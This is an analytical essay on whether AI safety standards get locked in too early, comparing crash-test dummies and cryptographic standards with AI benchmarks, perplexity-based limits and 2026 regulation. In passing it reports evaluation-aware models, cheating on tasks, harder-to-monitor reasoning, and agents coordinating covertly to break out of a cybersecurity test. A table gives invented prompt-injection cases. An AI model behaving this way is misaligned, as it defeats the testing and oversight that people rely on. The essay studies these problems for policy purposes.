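Crash-test dummies are the closest of these examples to AI evaluations, because people use both to measure danger. Car makers design cars to do well in the official tests, so they may neglect injuries that the dummies can't register.

General Motors developed the most widely used crash-test dummy, the Hybrid III, in the 1970s. It represents an average American man of the time, about 5 feet 9 inches tall and 171 pounds. US regulators accepted it for frontal crash tests in 1986. They added a female version in 2000, after air bags had killed a number of children and small adults. The female dummy is about 4 feet 11 inches tall and weighs 108 pounds, smaller than roughly 95 per cent of women. Its designers made it largely by scaling down the male dummy.

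As early as 1988, Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors, estimated that women aged 15 to 45 were about 25 per cent more likely than men to die from a similar impact. In 2011 Dipan Bose and colleagues found that women drivers wearing seat belts had 47 per cent higher odds of severe injury than men in comparable crashes. In 2019 Jason Forman and colleagues found that women had 73 per cent higher odds of serious injury than men in frontal crashes.

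These figures don't show how much a better dummy would help. Matthew Brumbelow and Jessica Jermakian of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that much of the difference in serious injuries between women and men came from the types of car and crash involved. Women tend to drive smaller cars, for example. But even in similar frontal crashes, women were more likely to injure their legs.

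The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, estimated in 2022 that women's extra risk of death was about 18 per cent in cars built before 2010 and about 6 per cent in newer ones. So the gap narrowed without a dummy of average female size, although the small female dummy may have contributed.

In November 2025 the US Department of Transportation released the design of a new female crash-test dummy, the THOR-05F. Its designers based it on women's anatomy, and it has many more sensors than the Hybrid III. But it again represents a small woman, and regulators still had to pass another rule before using it in official tests. Astrid Linder's team in Sweden had presented a dummy of an average woman in 2022, but designed it for rear-end collisions.

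Part of the delay is technical, because different laboratories must get the same readings from the same crash, and engineers need to know what forces injure women, while much of the older research used men's bodies. Part is administrative, because US regulations specify particular dummies. Adding one requires formal rulemaking, and car makers may then have to retest their models. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, recommended that the regulator draw up a plan, with milestones, for dealing with the dummies' limitations.

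### How long replacement took

Cases like these are well known partly because the standards took a long time to replace. Researchers have less reason to study standards that were easy to replace, so the famous cases probably make lock-in look more common than it is.

SHA-1 was itself a quick replacement. NIST had published an earlier version, now called SHA-0, in 1993. The US National Security Agency found a flaw in it, NIST announced a correction in 1994, and SHA-1 followed in April 1995. The change added only one small operation, and people had had little time to build products around the old version. Outside researchers published an attack on SHA-0 in 1998, three years after its replacement.

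The industry also moved fairly quickly to replace WEP, the original method of encrypting Wi-Fi. In August 2001 Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed how an eavesdropper could recover its secret key. The industry introduced a replacement, WPA, in 2003 and designed it so that much existing equipment needed only a software update. Even so, some users were slow to switch. The American retailer TJX was still using WEP in 2005, when thieves broke into its systems and began a theft of more than 45 million payment card numbers.

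| Old standard | Weakness known | Replacement | Time taken | Main reason for the speed or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SHA-0** | 1994 | 1995 | About 1 year | Little use so far, and a small correction |
| **WEP** | 2001 | 2003 | About 2 years | Much equipment needed only new software |
| **SHA-1 on websites** | 2005 | 2017 | About 12 years | Older browsers couldn't check the new certificates |
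| **SHA-1 in all US government uses** | 2005 | 2030 (planned) | Almost 26 years | Old systems, some of which the attacks don't endanger |
| **Single-hulled tankers in US waters** | 1989 | 2015 | Almost 26 years | Expensive ships with long working lives |
| **Crash-test dummy of an average man** | 1988 | Incomplete in late 2025 | About 37 years so far | Missing injury data and slow rulemaking |

The starting dates are debatable. Engineers had been working on double bottoms and double hulls since the early 1970s, and counting from then would add more than 15 years to the figure for tankers. Evans's 1988 estimate concerned women's risk of death and did not show that the dummy was to blame. Counting instead from the study by Bose and colleagues would reduce the delay to 14 years.

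The table leaves out the mid-deck tanker because nobody showed that it was better than the double hull. It also leaves out Rainbow and SIKE because they never became standards.

How quickly a standard was replaced seems to have depended less on how serious its weakness was than on how much people had built around it. Replacement was also easier when a small group could set a date for everyone, as the browser makers did. Replacing an AI safety test could be much quicker than replacing a tanker standard, because developers could run a new test without scrapping anything as expensive as a ship. But the dummies were also cheap compared with ships, and regulators still found them hard to replace because the rules specified them and engineers lacked the data to build better ones.

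## How to tell whether an AI safety standard is premature or inadequate

The second premise of the lock-in argument is that states and companies would choose an AI safety standard before the science is mature. To check this premise, we need a way to judge the measures they might choose. A standard is inadequate if it relies on a measure that misses the danger, and it is also premature if nobody yet knows enough to choose or build a better measure.

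Five tests cover most of the ways a standard can be premature or inadequate. The failures in this table are invented, and all involve the first section's example, a test of how much an AI model can help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen.

| A good safety measure | How the pathogen test could fail |
|---|---|
| **Tracks the danger:** scores rise and fall with the harm they are supposed to indicate | It asks for textbook facts, but the hard part of making a pathogen is the laboratory work |
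| **Gives comparable results:** equally dangerous systems get equal scores, whoever built them | One developer lets its model search the web during the test and another doesn't |
| **Has room above current systems:** it can still tell stronger systems apart | Every new model scores between 98 and 100 per cent |
| **Survives being optimised against:** scores keep their meaning when somebody tries to get a particular result | A developer trains its model to refuse the exact questions on the test, but the model answers them when reworded |
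| **Covers the routes to harm that matter:** it includes the main ways the harm could come about | It covers a person asking for advice, but not an AI agent that orders the materials itself |

How strictly to apply the tests depends on what the measure is for. A rough indicator may be enough to warn a government that models are improving quickly, but a capability limit needs a number precise enough to determine whether a company may release its product.

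### Two measures of programming ability

Developers have widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, to compare AI models. Programming ability matters for safety because a model that programs well might attack computer systems or speed up the development of more capable AI.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, which models had often failed to solve. At least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Scores could therefore be too low because of the faulty checks, or too high because models remembered the solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems, has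 since needed an audit too.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. METR times human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

Time horizon estimates have become imprecise for the most capable current systems. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR, where she works, estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could complete nearly all of METR's difficult tasks, and for many of the longest ones METR had only a guess at how long a person would take. If a standard had set a limit of 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence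 whether the model exceeded it.

That is a lot of uncertainty for a field that moves this fast. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), METR now thinks the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 5.3 hours to 66 hours would take about 13 months.

METR has since added much longer tasks. Its report on the results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". Writing harder questions can restore a test's room to measure improvement beyond current systems, but timing an expert even once on a task that takes a month is expensive.

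Time horizons may also fail to track the danger of AI taking over AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, months after METR had estimated one model's time horizon at about 12 hours.

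Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that METR's measure badly overstates what AI can do in real work. The comparison is loose, since the two organisations used different tasks, models and ways of judging success. But there is good reason to expect a gap, because a benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark, and much of research is deciding what to try next, which a computer can't mark.

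METR's November update tried to include some of this work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So a time horizon seems to be good evidence of progress on tasks with checkable answers, but weaker evidence of how soon AI could do research without people.

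### When the same model gets different results

Results are not always comparable, even when one organisation tests one model. In June 2026, METR gave three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that the figures were not robust.

Scoring rules can easily produce such a disagreement. In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, gets the answer to another 30 by cheating, and fails the rest. Its success rate is 70 per cent if the testers accept any correct answer, 40 per cent if they count cheating as failure, and about 57 per cent if they discard the attempts that involved cheating. Each rule is defensible, because cheating might show that the model is resourceful, which is relevant to danger, or only that the testers left the answers accessible. But a limit of 50 per cent would allow the model if cheating counted as failure and forbid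 it under the other two rules.

Comparisons between companies are harder still because much of the evidence is secret. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check that evidence or compare it with OpenAI's figures. The redactions may have been reasonable, since Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, but a common standard would need some way to handle evidence that companies keep secret.

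### Models that recognise a test

A safety standard that relies on tests may be inadequate if AI models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

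If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results can be very misleading. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 per cent of real situations, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see it misbehave in only 1 per cent of tests. Training that rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests could produce this difference in behaviour without the developer intending it.

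One safeguard is to have people or other AI systems read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs that it is planning something harmful or has detected that it is being tested. This works only if the reasoning is legible and reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began to release in September 2026, is harder to monitor. If this trend continues, testers will get less help from a model's reasoning just as its behaviour in tests becomes less reliable.

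A measure can also miss a route to harm altogether. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 had joined the attack. A test that gives one agent one task at a time would miss the danger of hundreds of agents working together, even if it accurately measured what each could do alone.

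### The proposal to limit log-perplexity

Most evaluations test what a model can do, so somebody must guess in advance which abilities matter. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should also track a very different measure, how well their models predict text.

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The tester looks up the probability of "chocolate" and takes its negative natural logarithm, which is 0 if the model was certain, about 0.69 if the probability was a half, and about 2.30 if it was a tenth.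 Doing the same for every token in a long text and averaging the results gives the log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

Here T is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The score is measured in nats, and a lower score means better predictions.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) explains that a model with a perplexity of k is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely tokens. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. Pachocki gave these log-perplexities, and the perplexities in the table are calculated from them.

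| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| **GPT-4** | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| **Recent models** | Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| **A newer model** | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
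| **Expected future models** | 0.68 to 0.7 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

Pachocki reasons from how developers build these models. They first pretrain a base model to predict a vast collection of text, then use further training and other techniques to draw out abilities the base model already has. If that is right, progress in prediction should come before new abilities, including ones that nobody has thought to test. How well a model predicts text has also remained a useful measure, while the benchmarks people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had little left to measure by the time of GPT-4.

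Pachocki worries most about the speed of AI progress. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and solutions began to arrive one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring AI probably wouldn't keep up.

He therefore proposed shared limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's chain of thought. They would then agree on the next capability limit, which would depend on both a measure and a required safeguard.

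### Equal models on opposite sides of a limit

Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies because they train on different mixtures of data and evaluate on different texts. Even on the same text, two equally good models can get different scores because their developers split it into tokens differently.

Suppose two developers' models each assign a text a total negative log-probability of 200 nats, so they predict the whole text equally well. Log-perplexity is this total divided by the number of tokens. The first developer's software splits the text into 250 tokens, so its model scores 200 / 250 = 0.8. The second developer's software uses longer tokens and splits the text into only 200, so its model scores 200 / 200 = 1.0.

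If developers had agreed to go no lower than 0.9, the first model would have broken the agreement and the second would have been well above the limit. The second developer could improve its model until its total loss on the text was only 181 nats, making it better than its competitor's, and still comply with a score of 0.905. A developer that wanted to avoid the limit could choose longer tokens.

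This might already affect OpenAI's figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the company may not have corrected for a change in how it split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method produced 5 per cent fewer tokens, a model whose total loss was 5 per cent lower would get the same score as before, and the improvement would not show.

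Developers can fix this by dividing the total by something that doesn't depend on the choice of tokens, such as the number of bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. If the text is 1,000 bytes long, both models score 200 / 1,000 = 0.2 nats per byte, or about 0.29 bits per byte, so they fall on the same side of any limit.

| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Total cost of the text** | 200 nats | 200 nats |
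| **Number of tokens** | 250 | 200 |
| **Cost per token** | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| **Past a limit of 0.9 per token?** | Yes | No |
| **Number of bytes** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Cost per byte** | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Researchers already use this method. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) compares models in bits per byte, and *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes similar corrections that divide by the number of characters or bytes. But negotiators would have to choose a new limit per byte, because 0.9 nats per token converts to 0.225 nats per byte with the first developer's tokens and 0.18 with the second's. Both models' losses are below the first figure but above the second.

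### Faults that remain after the repair

A per-byte score still depends on the choice of text. OpenAI chose its own code because the company now relies on it most to track its progress. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. Similarly, a future model trained mainly on biology could be worse than its rivals at predicting OpenAI's code but better at helping somebody make a pathogen.

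Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code. Keeping the text fixed makes successive OpenAI models easier to compare. But OpenAI probably wouldn't want competitors to see the code, and a text that every developer could see might end up in their training data. An independent body could keep a secret collection of code, scientific writing and ordinary prose, and test every company's base models on it. It would still have to decide how much weight to give each kind of text.

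Developers usually want their models to look strong on benchmarks, but a capability limit could also give them a reason to make a model look weaker than it is. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.8, and its developer adds noise that reduces the probability of every correct token by a tenth. Because −ln(0.9) is about 0.105, the log-perplexity rises to about 0.905, just enough to comply with the 0.9 limit. If the developer spreads the noise evenly, the model still ranks the possible tokens in the same order, so it loses little of its usefulness. The developer could also remove the noise after the inspection. An inspector who received only the final score could not detect the noise, though one with full access to the model might.

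A more serious weakness, which Pachocki also concedes, is that the score leaves out progress after pretraining. Training a model to reason step by step can make it far more capable without improving its log-perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, have similar scores on OpenAI's graph. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training. The change in tokens might partly explain why the scores stayed so similar, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score would therefore have done little to hold back the reasoning models that followed.

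Pachocki could reply that those abilities were already latent in GPT-4 and later training only drew them out. That may be true, but it makes a limit harder to rely on. A base model that seems safe when its developer measures it could become dangerous a year later if somebody finds a better way to train it further, and its log-perplexity would not reflect the change.

The score also has a floor, because nobody could predict every character of a text with certainty. Nobody knows where the floor is. A model that improves from 0.70 to 0.62 has eliminated 20 per cent of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.3, but 80 per cent if the floor is 0.6. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to correspond to large gains in intelligence, so equally spaced limits might allow unequal increases in danger.

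Finally, the score doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. The case for using it depends on better prediction leading to new abilities, and Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Mowshowitz quotes a similar remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Pachocki's forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.7 is based on a handful of models from one company. The drop from 0.76 to that range is about as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so it is reasonable to expect something important, but that doesn't show whether a limit of 0.7 would come too early or too late.

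### Supporters and critics

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Pachocki's post the most important thing the company had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra thought perplexity was a natural basis for limits in many schemes to slow AI development, and hoped other companies would publish their figures. Speaking personally, a colleague of hers at METR who writes as Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to computing power.

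That comparison matters because computing power is the obvious alternative. A limit on computing power becomes weaker as researchers learn to train equally good models with less of it. If a better method halved the computing power needed for a particular model, a developer could train a considerably stronger model within the old limit. A limit on log-perplexity would still apply, because log-perplexity measures how well the model predicts, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it.

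Mowshowitz's more modest argument seems hard to dispute. He thinks it would be fine if companies' scores weren't comparable at first, because the most useful information is how quickly each company's models are improving. Tracking this only requires each company to keep using the same text and scoring method. A sudden drop in a company's score could give regulators a reason to look more closely at a new model, even if nobody knew what the model could do.

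The critics mostly object to using the score to decide what developers may build. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, welcomes the figures but notes that they depend on the tokens and the text. He also argues that log-perplexity cannot be used to predict what an agent will do once it has access to other software. He would instead test whether models complete tasks, respect the limits on their access and behave safely in isolated environments. This is a strong objection to relying on log-perplexity alone, but the tests he recommends have their own weaknesses, since a model might recognise the isolated environment and behave better there.

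PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also said different companies' scores are not directly comparable. It adds that Google DeepMind researchers have shown that a low score does not prove accuracy. Their paper, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026), finds that a more confident model can get a better perplexity score than a more accurate one.

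Suppose only two tokens are possible at each point in a text. One model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 in 80 per cent of cases and 0.4 in the rest. Another gives it 0.95 in 70 per cent of cases and 0.3 in the rest. The token the first model rates more likely is correct more often, but the model's log-perplexity is about 0.59, worse than the second model's 0.40. This is a good reason not to treat small differences in log-perplexity between models as differences in ability, but a weaker objection to using the score to track large changes over several years.

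In its post of 30 November 2026, OpenAI did not reply to any of these critics by name. It called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and said that perplexity, combined with other evaluations, was the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds. The company wanted the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people could monitor the models, because more capable models had become harder to monitor. It also accepted that applying the standards would require some judgement.

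Adding other evaluations would help if they had different faults. Then a model that scored poorly at predicting text but well at hacking could still exceed a limit. But models might recognise several of the evaluations as tests, or all of them might miss the same danger, such as cooperation between agents. A developer could also dispute which evaluation should prevail when the results conflicted.

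The condition for moving past a limit raises the same problems as the limit itself. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' observation that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. If developers agreed that a monitor must catch 99 per cent of harmful plans, they would need a set of harmful plans to test it on. That set wouldn't include plans that a model had hidden well enough, so the developers might satisfy the condition and still be unable to monitor the model.

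### Whether the second premise holds

The evidence supports the second premise most strongly for capability limits. If states or companies fixed a numerical limit in late 2026, they would have to choose among measures with known faults, and they would have no good way to tell how much danger a given number represented. They could reasonably disagree about whether to use task lengths, perplexity or something else. But they haven't chosen yet. Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a date, and he asked for more openness partly so that researchers could find better ways to compare base models.

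The concern about lock-in is much weaker for reporting rules. A company can publish its log-perplexity on a fixed text without claiming to know which score is dangerous. It can also disclose how it splits the text into tokens and whether it has changed its method. Such a rule might still require the wrong information, but the company could later supply more useful information without persuading its competitors to change their models.

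Waiting for better science would also not be enough to fix some faults in a standard. Researchers can fix some measurement problems, since scoring per byte takes a single division and better tasks can make time horizons more precise. But no amount of work on today's models can establish exactly which abilities future models will have, and developers will still have reasons to manipulate a limit after researchers have perfected the measure.

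## How AI safety standards become entrenched, and how they have changed

The lock-in argument's third premise, that a poor choice would persist, is hard to test on AI safety standards because they are too new for any to have lasted decades. But legislators, auditors, insurers and diplomats have begun to build on them. How hard it then is to change a standard depends on who would have to agree and how much the change would burden them.

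### Harmonised standards in the EU

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, applies many of its duties to "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. It states those duties in general terms. For instance, a provider must manage risks and ensure that its system is accurate enough for its purpose. The European Commission asks European standards bodies to work out the technical details in "harmonised standards".

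Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators start by assuming that it has met the legal duties the standard covers. A company may prove compliance another way, but it then has to make the whole case itself. Doing more than the standard asks earns no stronger presumption. So even though the standard is voluntary, nearly all companies can easily end up doing what it asks and no more. This legal advantage doesn't depend on how many other companies follow the standard, so it could keep a poor one in place even without a network effect.

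If a harmonised standard proved poor, a member state or the European Parliament could object, and the Commission could withdraw its reference to the standard. Replacing the standard would take longer. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies for the first AI standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" as a stopgap, but companies that had arranged their testing and paperwork around the old standard would still have to redo much of it. A regulator might therefore reasonably leave a moderately flawed standard in place.

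The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the duties. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the law moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### State laws and the audit business

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report certain serious incidents to the state. Each developer writes its own framework and can change it, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore fix a poor framework on its own.

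Recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November 2026 would give the state a much larger role. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a model shut down immediately in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Correcting a poor baseline would take a new rule from a state agency, or a new statute if the legislature had written the details into the law. An agency can usually act faster than the legislature, but developers could challenge its rules in court.

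Newsom had already signed two laws that prepare for a larger AI audit industry. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

Auditors can entrench a standard even when the law is easy to change. An audit firm trains its staff and builds its tools around a particular standard, which gives the firm a commercial reason to defend it. A developer that has just paid for a certificate has a similar reason. Suppose 15 developers each pay $3 million for a certificate that lasts three years, and the state replaces the standard after one year. If they all had to be certified again immediately, they would lose the remaining two years of their certificates, worth $30 million in total. The state could avoid this loss by accepting the old certificates until they expire, but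 some developers would then keep working to a faulty standard for two years after its replacement.

### Self-regulation by the leading developers

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the body would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

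*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned authority is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. But a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules. The new body's founders could correct a poor standard or weaken a good one without any government's approval.

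*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of The Information's report, describes plans by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for an AI safety body. The body would support outside testing before release and set rules for reporting incidents, qualifications for auditors, and the thresholds that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

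A company in that position would have to meet a standard that its competitors had written. Some people in the industry fear that the body will keep rivals out. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has raised a similar concern about AI companies that ask for exemptions from competition law to coordinate on safety. He said this could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). His concern suggests that if complying with a standard cost newcomers more than it cost these companies, they might keep it even after it stopped improving safety. It doesn't show that their standards would be bad.

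The same concern applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control: a company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, hires an outside auditor, and appoints a board committee to oversee the results. The accord imposes no penalties, names no auditors and sets no technical standards for what auditors must test.

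The agreement has too little technical content to lock anyone into a poor test, but it says the measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations" later. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece, argues that the signatories would then have written the law in advance, since they already have all four layers, while smaller developers would have to pay to build them. If Congress also barred the states from requiring more, the accord's minimum would become the maximum, and only Congress could raise it.

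The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that, even without a new law, the FTC might be able to punish companies that break their public commitments. That would make commitments harder to abandon, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less.

### Guidance and declarations

Also in the autumn of 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on what developers should do when AI agents escape their controls. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, from limiting what an agent can reach to notifying the government.

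National Law Review expects the practices in the agencies' guidance to become the benchmark for judging whether a company has acted reasonably, and expects the guidance's definitions to shape contracts, insurers' questionnaires and lawsuits. A company that was sued could defend itself by showing that it had followed the guidance, but it would have to justify using a different method, even a better one. The agencies can revise the guidance at any time, but contracts already signed would keep the old terms until the parties renegotiated them or the contracts expired.

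Guidance is much easier to change than a statute. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and 17 days later the agencies' guidance used the new term throughout. But a president cannot change a law's wording, so the order applied only to communications and "non-statutory documents", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes.

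International declarations bind their signatories even less. The Paris call for AI safety and security was announced on 9 November 2026. BetaKit reports that Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway support it, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports seven companies.) The supporters agreed to disclose the abilities and risks of their most capable models, and to develop and follow common technical standards. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

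A signatory would therefore lose almost nothing by leaving the Paris call. The call would affect lock-in mainly through the common standards promised in it. Countries in a hurry to agree on a test would probably adopt an existing one, and each would then have the same reasons to stay with it as the states in the game of one hundred states.

In September, OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal, urging the US government to lead a global standards effort for AI systems that improve themselves. Sam Altman also called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council on 23 September. If such a standard spread from the United States to its allies, replacing it would probably require American consent, because no smaller country could offer the others comparable market access. But OpenAI's proposal was only a request, and the White House endorsed the voluntary accord the following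 week.

These measures had reached very different stages by the start of December 2026:

| Measure | Status | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| **EU harmonised standards for high-risk AI** | The duties they support begin in December 2027 and August 2028 | The Commission can withdraw a reference, but standards bodies would normally write the replacement |
| **California's SB 53** | In force since January 2026 | Developers can change their own frameworks, and the legislature can change the law |
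| **New York's RAISE Act**, another law on frontier developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The state legislature and governor |
| **California's SB 813 and AB 1405** | Signed, with state agencies under orders to speed up the work | The state legislature and governor |
| **California's baseline standards** | Proposed | The legislature would first have to adopt them |
| **Standards Authority for Frontier AI** | Planned, with no reliable confirmation of a launch | Its founding companies |
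| **White House accord** | Signed, not legally binding | Each company, for its own conduct |
| **US incident guidance** | Version 1.0, voluntary | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| **Paris call** | Open to new signatories, no penalties | Each signatory, for its own conduct |
| **OpenAI's call for US-led global standards** | A request | Governments would first have to act on it |

### How a definition could spread

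The October guidance's definition of a "control incident" looks sensible in context but could do harm if legislators copied it. It covers incidents in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it.

This matters because of prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. If the agent obeys, a footnote in the guidance classes its actions as instructed, so they don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. The footnote treats a model with a deliberately planted backdoor in the same way. Some invented cases show where the line falls:

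| What happens | Is it a control incident? |
|---|---|
| An agent that should be repairing a program breaks out of its test environment to look for the answers | Yes, because nobody told it to |
| Hidden text on a web page tells an agent to send a customer's files to a stranger, and it does | No, because an attacker directed it |
| After obeying the hidden text, the agent switches off its monitoring, which the attacker had not asked for | Probably, because of the second action |
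| A developer tells an agent to attack a practice network, but somebody has left it connected to the internet and the agent attacks a real company | Debatable, because the developer ordered an attack, but not on that company |

The agencies don't fully justify the exclusion, but they come close in another footnote. They explain there that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. Prompt injection starts with an outside attacker, and organisations already have procedures for dealing with attackers. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation from May 2026 (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), had likewise listed prompt injection as an attack on AI, separately from misuse and malfunction.

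The distinction is also useful in practice. After a prompt injection, a developer needs to find the attacker's text, block it and look for other victims. If an agent exceeds its instructions with no outside prompting, the fault may lie in its training, and every copy of the model may share it. The guidance therefore advises developers to investigate similar agents and to avoid reinforcing the bad behaviour when they resume training. A team that grouped the two kinds of incident would find it harder to tell whether its models were becoming less obedient.

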